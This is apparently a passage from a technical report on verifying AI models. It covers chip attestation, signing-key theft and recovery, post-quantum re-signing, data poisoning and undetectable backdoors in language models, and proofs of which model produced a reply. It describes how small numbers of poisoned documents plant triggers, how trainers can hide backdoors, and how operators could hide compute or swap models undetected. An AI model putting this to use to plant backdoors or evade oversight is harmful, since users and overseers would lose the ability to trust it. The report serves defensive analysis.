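Each outside check ultimately relies on a manufacturer's root key. Gloria Z regards this as the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports of any software, even without a chip. Only a few companies can do this, chiefly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and all three are American. China would have no more reason to trust their certificates for an American training run than to trust an American registry. Customers in Europe have similar but milder doubts. Germany's federal office for information security is among those questioning whether trusted execution environments (TEEs) can give Europe real independence from foreign suppliers.

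A chip could carry keys from several parties, so that no single company could certify a fake chip. It might also derive its key from tiny physical differences from manufacturing, so that nobody in the factory would have to choose and record it. Either change would require new chips, and neither would protect a key from the chip's owner.

### Is auditability the largest gap?

Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem with TEEs is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Buyers can't inspect the design, the supply chain or the factory, so anyone relying on an attestation report has to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator. Gloria Z proposes open hardware, whose designs anyone can examine. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are working on open designs for security chips, and some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. Cryptographic software and the Linux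 kernel also became open, partly because rivals who all depended on them wanted to check them.

Commercial demand could help make attestation easier to check. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to assure customers that nobody at the company can read their conversations with an AI model. But these companies mostly need protection from a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. Gloria Z concedes that they would gain little from defending against a state that controls the data centre and can pressure chip makers.

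Gloria Z is probably right about auditability in the case of an agreement between rival states. Fear of secret tampering led Cankaya to design an inspection system without trusted chips. Even an open design would only partly solve the problem, because somebody would have to show that the factory had followed it.

A hospital or a regulator that wants to check an American developer, however, has more reason to worry about physical attacks than about a secret flaw planted by Intel. Such a flaw is possible, but nobody has shown that one exists, whereas researchers have shown twice that someone with physical access can forge Intel's reports cheaply. Gloria Z counts physical attacks among the problems that years of testing and repair can reduce. That may be true of future chips, but the servers now in data centres will keep the weakness, and a published design wouldn't remove it.

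Even if a chip's reports were always accurate, there would be another gap, which Gloria Z describes as having no settled solution. Each report covers one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start a second one beside it that produces no report. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 graphics chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and its operator diverts 1% of that capacity. The hidden work would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days. The reports inspectors saw would still be true, so they would have to find the missing capacity by other means, such as power meters, network taps and compute accounting.

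Researchers could directly test whether hardware attestation can replace trust in the provider. They could give a skilled team an attesting server, a good laboratory and several months, and ask it to produce a valid report of a training run that never took place. Today's processors would fail this test. If a new generation passed repeatedly, outsiders would have a good reason to believe reports from a data centre whose owner they distrusted. The test should include graphics chips, and a separate trial should use at least a few thousand of them, since nobody has yet published an attested training run near that scale.

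Replacing trust in the manufacturer would require a public design for the security parts, and inspectors from several countries to compare that design with chips chosen at random from the production line. It would also require that no single company or government hold the root key alone. Until such chips exist, an attested report is most useful when the developer rents its machines from an independent provider, or when a third party that both sides accept guards the servers.

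## Signing keys: online, offline, stolen and replaced

Like chip makers, developers that sign models, providers that sign usage records and registries that sign their entries must guard their private keys. Anyone who obtains one can sign statements in the holder's name. A theft also casts doubt on everything signed with the key before it. A signature has no reliable date of its own, so a thief can sign a poisoned model in June and date it March. Users who learn of the theft can't tell the real March signatures from the forged ones, and may have to stop trusting them all.

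### Online and offline keys

An online key is stored on a networked machine, where a program can sign with it in milliseconds at any hour. An offline key is stored on a device with no network connection, perhaps in a safe. To use it, someone carries a file's hash to the device, checks it, signs it there, and carries the signature back. This may take two people 15 minutes, whatever the size of the model.

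An intruder who reaches an online key can copy it, so many companies keep such keys in a hardware module that signs on request but doesn't release the key. However, *Diplomat* (2016), a paper on protecting public software collections, warns that an intruder may still be able to use the module to sign malicious files. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats such misuse as equivalent to theft, because the recipient's software can't distinguish the two.

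They describe two examples from 2008. An intruder at Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, signed several malicious versions of a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed that its custom hardware had kept the key safe, but the company had no secure way to make users' machines reject the malicious versions. At Fedora, a related free system, an intruder reached the server that held the signing key. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed the passphrase on that same server. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder had obtained the old key, he could have sent users his own key the same way.

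### How The Update Framework limits the damage

Samuel and colleagues introduced The Update Framework (TUF), which gives each key a limited job and protection suited to that job. Each of TUF's four main roles signs a small file of information about the software.

1. The root role lists the public keys of all the other roles. Its own public keys come with the user's software, and its private keys stay offline.
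2. The targets role lists the hashes of the files that users may install. It can delegate part of this work, for example by letting one team's key approve only the files in that team's folder.
3. The snapshot role lists the current version of every targets list, so that an attacker can't combine an old list from one team with a new list from another.
4. The timestamp role uses an online key to sign the hash of the latest snapshot at short intervals. Each statement soon expires, perhaps after a day, so an attacker can't replay an old one for long.

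A role can have several keys and require a set number of them to sign. The table assumes that the thief can also answer users' download requests, for instance by taking over the site.

| Keys stolen | What the thief can do | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | keep showing users an old snapshot until that snapshot expires | the root holders name a new key |
| timestamp and snapshot | also combine lists that never belonged together | the root holders name new keys |
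| a delegated key | approve altered files in one folder, though he usually needs the online keys too | the delegating role signs a list that omits the key |
| enough targets keys | approve any altered file, with the same proviso | the root holders name new keys |
| too few root keys to sign | nothing yet | the remaining root holders replace them |
| enough root keys to sign | replace every other key and approve anything | new root keys must reach users by another route |

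If a developer withdraws a model after finding a backdoor in it, a thief with the timestamp key could hide the withdrawal, and users would go on downloading the bad version. It would be much worse if the thief could approve a model he made himself. In that case, The Update Framework's specification advises assuming that the attackers have taken over users' machines, and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

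TUF also avoids Fedora's mistake. Users' software accepts a new list of root keys only if the list is signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones, so a thief with one old key can't replace the list with his own.

A site for sharing models gains new authors all the time, so using an offline key to approve each one is impractical. *Diplomat* therefore uses online keys for routine work and offline keys with authority over them. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a break-in at the site then exposes only the online keys, which the operators can revoke and replace using the offline ones. Some companies already work this way. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, the documentation of a service for updating connected devices, shows customers how to replace an initial online root key with an offline one, and requires at least two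 signatures for production releases.

### Thousands of checkpoints and one release

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every half hour, for a total of 4,320. If signing each one with an offline key took two people 15 minutes, each person would spend 1,080 hours on it. An online key could sign them all with no noticeable delay, but the release signature matters far more, and the developer needs it only once. TUF's roles suggest a way to divide the signing between online and offline keys.

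- A release role, with three offline keys of which two must sign, approves the final manifest.
- Each week, the release role delegates to a new online key. That key may approve only checkpoints from this run, and its authority ends after eight days.
- Once a day, a program combines the day's checkpoint signatures into one hash and sends it to a registry or a public log.

The holders of the offline keys then need to meet 14 times, for 13 weekly delegations and one release. Each online key signs at most 336 checkpoints. A thief who steals an online key can forge checkpoints for that week, but users' software won't accept any of them as the release. The daily hashes prevent the thief from adding forgeries to past days.

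A thief who can sign checkpoints could still do serious harm from inside the training system. When machines fail, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint. If the thief has replaced that checkpoint and signed the replacement, training continues from poisoned weights, and the release team later signs the result with its carefully guarded keys. Large runs restart often. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. Before signing, the release team should check that the weights loaded at each restart match a hash already stored off-site. It could also replay a few training steps around each restart, since a few hundred checks are manageable.

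### Three keys out of five

Suppose each of five root keys has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. If three keys must sign, a thief needs at least three. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

If signing requires any three of five keys, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that enough keys are stolen to forge a signature is about 0.12% a year, compared with 5% for a single key. The remaining holders can also still sign if two keys are lost. Requiring all five keys would be safer against theft, but if each key had a 5% chance of being lost each year, the developer would have a 23% chance every year of being unable to sign.

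The 0.12% figure applies only if the holders replace every key at least once a year. If they never replace them and nobody notices the thefts, each key has a 40% chance of being stolen within ten years, and the chance that a thief has at least three of them rises to 32%.

The assumption that the keys are compromised independently is shakier. If there is a 1% yearly chance of some event that exposes all five keys together, the total risk is about 1.1%, nearly ten times the calculated figure. Such an event is plausible. Samuel and colleagues note that faulty software has repeatedly generated weak keys, including thousands in active use, and that attackers could often recover the private keys quickly. If the same faulty program generated all five keys, they would all fail for the same reason. Five keyholders who work for one company or live in one country could also all be ordered to sign by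 the same chief executive or court. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a government could compel a certification authority to issue a false certificate.

The key holders may also rely on the same screen to check what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange that required several people to approve a transfer. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed the transfer, so the signers couldn't properly see what they were approving. A release team that reads a hash from a single company server could make the same mistake.

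A developer could give one key each to its security team, its compute provider, an outside auditor, a registry and a university in another country, and have each compute the model's hash on its own equipment. The holders would report to different people and use different software. But an outside holder can be slow or unwilling to sign, as can also happen with joint approval for training runs, and an urgent revocation may be needed outside working hours.

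### Short-lived certificates and public logs

With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, described earlier, signers don't need to keep a long-lived key. The signer's program creates a new key pair for each model and deletes the private key after signing the model and logging the signature, so someone who breaks in later can't steal it.

The certificate has expired by the time a user checks the model, so she needs to know that the signer used it while it was valid. The log records the date, and Sigstore has the signer publish a proof that the entry is in the log, which lets her check the signature years later.

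The operator of a transparency log uses a Merkle tree to combine all its entries into one value, and publishes it regularly. Anyone who kept last month's value can ask for a short list of hashes showing that the current log still contains last month's entries in the same order. If the operator has deleted or backdated an entry, the hashes don't match. An operator could show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the values they receive.

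A log can also preserve earlier signatures when a long-lived key is stolen. Suppose someone steals a developer's key on 1 June. The developer revokes it and announces that only signatures logged before that date still count. The thief can backdate a signature on a poisoned model to March, but can't add an entry to the March part of the log. The developer needs to re-sign only the models logged since the theft.

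To choose the cut-off, the developer has to know when the theft happened. If it can show only that the key was safe in February, it should reject everything logged after February, including its own legitimate signatures.

Sigstore's method also shifts some of the risk to the developer's account and to Sigstore's certificate service. A thief who takes over the account can obtain a genuine certificate, and one who steals the service's key can impersonate anyone. Sigstore protects its own root with TUF, which requires signatures from three of five key holders to change it.

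### DigiNotar, SolarWinds and Microsoft

Three well-documented cases show how such systems fail in practice.

| Case | Who held the key | Time before anyone stopped the misuse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | a Dutch certification authority | about seven weeks | browsers removed its root, and the company went bankrupt |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | a software developer | about nine months | rebuilt systems, a new certificate and re-signed products |
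| Microsoft, 2023 | a cloud company | about six weeks | a replacement key and stronger key management |

DigiNotar issued certificates confirming the identity of websites, including many of the Dutch government's. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and from 10 July issued at least 531 false certificates. The signing keys were stored in hardware modules, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent commands to the modules. DigiNotar found the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could identify, without warning the public. It missed one for google.com. In late August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a help forum why a browser was rejecting Google's certificate. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false google.com certificate. Fox-IT couldn't rule out that the intruder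 had issued more false certificates.

The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations in September. At its request, Microsoft delayed the update that removed DigiNotar's root from Dutch computers, because a sudden removal would have cut off public services. A state that runs a model registry could face the same choice. If hospitals and banks refuse any model without a valid registry signature, officials will be reluctant to revoke the registry's key even when they know it is unsafe. The state should therefore have a second root in users' software in advance. It should also be required to disclose any break-in. DigiNotar kept its break-in secret, which gave the intruder another six weeks.

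Intruders got SolarWinds, an American company that sells software for managing networks, to sign malicious code with its genuine certificate, without stealing its key. The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, put a program on the machine that built the finished software. It swapped one source file during the build and restored the original afterwards, and SolarWinds signed the result. The malicious updates went out from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers received them. FireEye, a security company, discovered them in December while investigating a break-in to its own systems. US officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had exploited further. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected products. SolarWinds kept its old certificate in use until March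 2021 to give customers time to install newly signed versions.

For a model developer, this is the most worrying of the three cases. Five careful holders of an offline key would have signed the same poisoned software unless at least one of them had built it separately and compared the results. Rebuilding a large model isn't practical, so its developer would have to rely on the outside hashes and replays suggested above.

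The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the Microsoft case and reported in 2024. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused an outage, and it hadn't yet automated the process. From May 2023, hackers linked to China used the key to forge tokens and read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. A flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with a consumer key give access to business accounts too.

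The State Department noticed the misuse in mid-June, about a month after it began, because the department paid for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Microsoft invalidated the key within weeks. The Board found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. If the key had signed models, the only safe cut-off for trusting its signatures would therefore have been some time in 2016.

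A compute provider that certified training runs would need a similar key, because software would sign the usage records automatically. The provider should replace the key on a fixed schedule. Recipients should also check what each key is for, so that a key for billing records can't be used to approve a model. If the provider gave customers the logs at no extra charge, more of them could catch problems it had missed.

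### What AI found in cryptography

All these defences rely on the assumption that a thief has to steal a key or trick someone into using it. That assumption became less safe in December 2026.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to start moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It said discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a separate statement quoted in TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'*, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but presented no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026), Reuters could not reconcile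 the two statements. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported a faster move.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) gave some details in a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. A software patch can't remove these flaws, because they lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

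The statement doesn't name the algorithms or specify how much computing power an attack would need. It also doesn't specify whether an attacker could forge signatures or only read encrypted messages, which is what a model signer most needs to know. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told one questioner to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. Most digital signatures in use rely on one of these two families of mathematics.

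Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and "valid". The centre said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use, but not the post-quantum ones. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies appear to be continuing their tests, although the NSA had reportedly asked them to suspend the research.

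AI companies may benefit from stories about how powerful their models are, but the British agency has no such interest, and the companies' new deadline is costly to meet. It seems reasonable to plan as though RSA and elliptic-curve signatures will become forgeable, without assuming that anyone can forge them today.

### Why a threshold doesn't help when the algorithm fails

A signature is secure because nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one. If a weakness makes that calculation practical, a forger can work out three of the five private root keys from the public keys, which every user already has. Keeping the private keys in safes on different continents doesn't prevent this, and the holders won't notice anything missing.

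The five thefts in the earlier calculation are then no longer independent. If one key takes a month of computing to break, three take three months, or one month with three times as many machines. Replacing a broken key with another of the same type protects the holder only for as long as it takes to break the new one.

This matters for existing systems because they often use similar types of keys. The Update Framework's reference implementation defines three types, one based on RSA and two on elliptic curves. If Prince's hint is right and extends to signatures, all three are affected. But the specification allows other types, so a developer can add them without abandoning the design.

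A threshold would help if the keys used different mathematics. Suppose two of the five root keys use elliptic curves, two use lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) and one uses only hash functions. A forger who breaks elliptic curves gets two keys and still needs a third. The honest holders can still sign a new root list with the other three keys. They should do so quickly, because if each of those keys has a 5% yearly risk of compromise, the forger has about a 14% chance of getting a third within a year.

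A public log can also preserve signatures from before the break. The log's structure depends on hashes, and the companies' findings probably don't break common hash functions, since one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from them. The operator's own signature on the log might become forgeable, so the proof has to rely on copies of old log values that other people kept. Users must then decide which entries are old enough to trust. An entry from 2024 is safer than one from late 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say when the danger began, because the companies haven't said when they found the weaknesses, and another laboratory or intelligence agency may have found them earlier.

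### Re-signing with post-quantum signatures

NIST's main post-quantum signature algorithm is ML-DSA, which uses lattices. The NSA's approved list, as shown in a presentation by Stern (2026), includes ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the algorithm, for general use. For signing software and firmware, the list also includes LMS and XMSS, which rely only on hash functions.

In a simple hash-based signature, the signer chooses two secret random numbers for each bit she will sign and publishes their hashes. She reveals the first number to sign a 0 and the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the published hash, while a forger would have to reverse the hash. Signing a 256-bit hash takes 256 pairs. She can use each pair only once, because someone who has seen both numbers can sign either bit. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this method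 and place many one-time keys under a single Merkle tree.

| Scheme | What it relies on | Size of a signature | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, common today | elliptic curves | 64 bytes | existing systems during the changeover |
| ML-DSA-87 | structured lattices | 4,627 bytes | frequent online signatures, such as checkpoints |
| LMS or XMSS | hash functions | usually a few kilobytes | rare offline signatures, with strict records |
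| SLH-DSA | hash functions | about 8 to 50 kilobytes | rare offline signatures |

Signature size hardly matters for models, since signing all 4,320 checkpoints with ML-DSA-87 would add about 20 megabytes, far less than a single checkpoint. It matters more that an LMS or XMSS signer must never use the same one-time key twice. Restoring the signing device from an old backup may cause accidental reuse, which could let an attacker forge a signature. Used keys are easy to track at fourteen signatures per training run, so these schemes suit a release team but not a busy server. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, and Akamai's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that NIST has drafted versions of it with smaller signatures for software and certificates.

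Recent research gives some reason to prefer hash-based signatures for root keys that must last a decade. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattices. The papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the new quantum attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. At the sizes in use, the attack would take more computing than older attacks, which are already impractical. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the work lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that the panel expects improvements to the attack soon. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum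 transition on track* notes that the attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, which is hash-based.

Keyfactor, a company that sells certificate management, reports that another candidate, the designers' proposed signature scheme HAWK, left NIST's selection process after an AI-led attack in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the independent panel recommends combining schemes with different mathematics and making each easy to replace. One way to combine schemes is a composite signature, which has an old part and a post-quantum part that must both be valid. Akamai says that many engineers at the IETF doubt that signatures need this. Their doubts concern quantum computers, and a signer who worries about new mathematics has a better reason to use two schemes.

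iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists the NSA's steps, which include an inventory, new roots of trust, reissued certificates and re-signed software. For a model developer, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. List every signed model, the key that signed it and the software that checks it.
2. Create new root keys offline and get their public halves to users.
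3. Hash the stored files again and compare them with records that outsiders hold, such as log entries, to make sure that nobody has altered them.
4. Sign each manifest with the new keys. The weights stay the same.
5. After a fixed date, have users' software reject the old signatures.

The second step is urgent because a developer can safely introduce the new root with an update signed by the old one only while the old algorithm is still sound. Once someone can forge the old signatures, that update might come from the forger, and users are in the same position as Fedora's users in 2008. They would have to get the new key when they install new software or by some other separate route. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on updating small devices, notes that TUF's first root keys reach users this way, at manufacture or installation.

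People tend to postpone the last step because it breaks old software. But as long as a program accepts either kind of signature, a forger can use the weaker one. The NSA warned against leaving old settings switched on. Its list also calls for SHA-384 or SHA-512, so a developer that follows it exactly would have to replace the SHA-256 hashes in its manifests too. Doing so requires reading every file again, which takes little besides machine time.

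Hardware will take longest to move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA considers firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust particularly hard to update, and some devices will need replacing. *T-Edge* (2024) explains that nobody can revoke a chip's root secret if it is permanently fused and the design left no spare room. ADMIN's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026) quotes a Cloudflare researcher who recommends upgrading long-term keys first and expects the whole effort to take years. US agencies have until the end of 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems, more than four years after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish.

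Some models no longer have anyone to re-sign them, because the developer has closed or lost interest. An archive or registry could check the old signature now, while forging one is presumably still infeasible, and sign a dated statement that the model's hash had a valid signature from the developer. Each statement would take up a few kilobytes. Users would have to trust the archive or registry to date the statement correctly, but they would no longer depend on an old key that nobody can replace.

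## What a valid attestation does not show

Even if every signing key is safe, every chip reports accurately and every proof of training is sound, attestations don't show how a model will behave. They would let a hospital establish that its copy of a model is the developer's release, and that the release came from a run on the listed data. If the hospital used the model over the internet, it would also need evidence that the service was running that model. If it used a modified copy, it would need evidence of what the modifier had done.

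### Poison in the declared data

If someone slips malicious text into the data before the developer hashes it, the text becomes part of the declared data, and a training run carried out as declared passes every check.

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractically large amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

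The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this didn't weaken the attack.

An auditor who read documents at random would probably miss the poisoned ones. If clean and poisoned documents had the same average length, the largest dataset would hold about 155 million documents. Reading 10,000 of them would turn up a poisoned one about 1.6% of the time. To have an even chance of finding one, the auditor would have to read about 430,000.

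Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. One result that favours defenders is that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, although the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

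Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more cautious and fits the evidence better. It points out that the 250 documents taught models only to produce gibberish, and that the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as when and how to leak data. But an attacker who can publish 250 documents can often publish 25,000, so the exact figure may matter less than the finding that the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset.

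Newer attacks use poison that is harder to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe two that target the later stages of training. In one, called Phantom Transfer, researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would cause, and the model still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In the other, neither the trigger nor the malicious behaviour has to appear in the data, because the model being trained learns both by generalising from other examples. Even if a developer honestly disclosed the whole of such a dataset, an auditor could read all of it without seeing anything wrong.

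### Backdoors that nobody can find

Auditors could examine the finished model instead of its data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this has limits too. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company builds in a backdoor and keeps the secret key. Anyone with the key can work out a few small changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount, that will make the model approve it.

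The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies when examiners can query a model but can't see inside it. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and nobody without the backdoor's secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

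A stronger theorem shows that, for two simple kinds of model, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the examiner has the weights and the training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that nobody can efficiently find a hidden cluster of connected points in a large random network.

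Neither theorem implies that every backdoor is undetectable, and testers do find crude ones. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the stronger result extends to other popular training methods. But if their assumptions hold, no method of querying a model can guarantee that it has no backdoors.

In the stronger theorem, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, such as those that set the starting weights. A proof of training that covered the program and the data but accepted the trainer's random numbers would therefore pass. Committing to the starting weights doesn't show that they were chosen at random.

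Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The checker could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or several parties could generate them together, as long as at least one was honest. The first seems easy to apply to a large run, since a developer could commit to its code and data, then take its random seed from a public source that it doesn't control. This works best when the customer specifies the training method and hires a company only for its computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as the developer of a large model does.

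A defender can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because backdoors built from digital signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input triggers the backdoor. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

### Which model answered

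Customers who have no files to hash can't tell whether a provider has switched models or an intruder has altered the replies. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using short zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model produced the outputs behind its published test results. The same kind of proof can show that a particular model produced an ordinary reply.

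On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that produces such proofs for a very large model.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Preparing it takes about 39 minutes, and it serves for about 16 million requests.
2. The customer downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 megabytes, and sends a request as usual.
3. After replying, the provider computes a proof that the committed model gives this output for this input. The proof doesn't reveal the weights.
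4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This takes an ordinary processor and no graphics chip.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 chip handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

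Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as processing the same text with ordinary serving software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, was much slower, taking 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

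Customers could check a random sample of replies instead of demanding a proof of every one. Suppose a provider answers a million requests and secretly sends 1% of them to a cheaper model. If customers later demand proofs for 1,000 replies chosen at random, the chance that all 1,000 came from the right model is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Producing the proofs would add less than 10% to the provider's chip time.

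This plan requires honest replies to pass FlashProve's strict check, but at present ordinary ones generally fail it. FlashProve proves what a whole-number version of the model would output if it always chose the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services normally calculate with rounded decimals and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position.

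*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, cites Anthropic's finding that the whole-number version's top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the provider cheated. To avoid such failures, the provider could serve the whole-number version, or customers could accept FlashProve's looser rule, which allows lower-scoring tokens within set limits but doesn't establish how the provider produced the text.

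FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only on mixture-of-experts models. By default a proof checks a single token, so the customer has to ask for a check of the whole reply. Even that check, Solberg notes, doesn't detect whether the provider cut the reply short. The time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

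The customer also needs to get the commitment from someone she trusts. If the provider supplies it, a valid proof shows only that the reply came from whatever model the provider committed to. An evaluator that tested the model could publish the commitment with its results, or a registry that records hashes could publish it.

Solberg's Sable produces proofs that cover a whole reply, including its random choices and stopping point, for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

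Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to proofs about a whole-number substitute for the model, because customers don't use the substitute. Song's design leaves the provider's ordinary software in place, records its calculations, and proves that a random sample of them is correct to within normal rounding. The provider also commits to its hidden prompts and sampling rule, because a provider could use the right weights and still save money by shortening the model's reasoning.

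Under Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering the share that can be skipped to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with samples.

*TOPLOC* describes a method that needs much less computation. It stores a fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model generates text. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, so the method would suit an auditor with access to them better than an ordinary customer.

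| System | Main test model | What the checker receives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 18.78 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times the chip time of processing the text |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | about 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times the time of computing the same tokens |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights | about 8 megabytes | 450 seconds on one graphics chip |
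| TOPLOC | 8 billion weights | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | checking is faster than producing the reply |

None of these systems checks whether the answer is correct or safe. If a model has a backdoor and a request contains the trigger, the malicious reply still gets a valid proof because the committed weights produced it.

### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

Anthropic's test used a modified version of Meta's model. A third party had compressed the weights to four bits each, and Anthropic's team then converted the model to whole-number arithmetic. A FlashProve proof shows that a reply came from the converted model. A customer who wants to know whether the reply came from Meta's model also needs evidence that both conversions were faithful.

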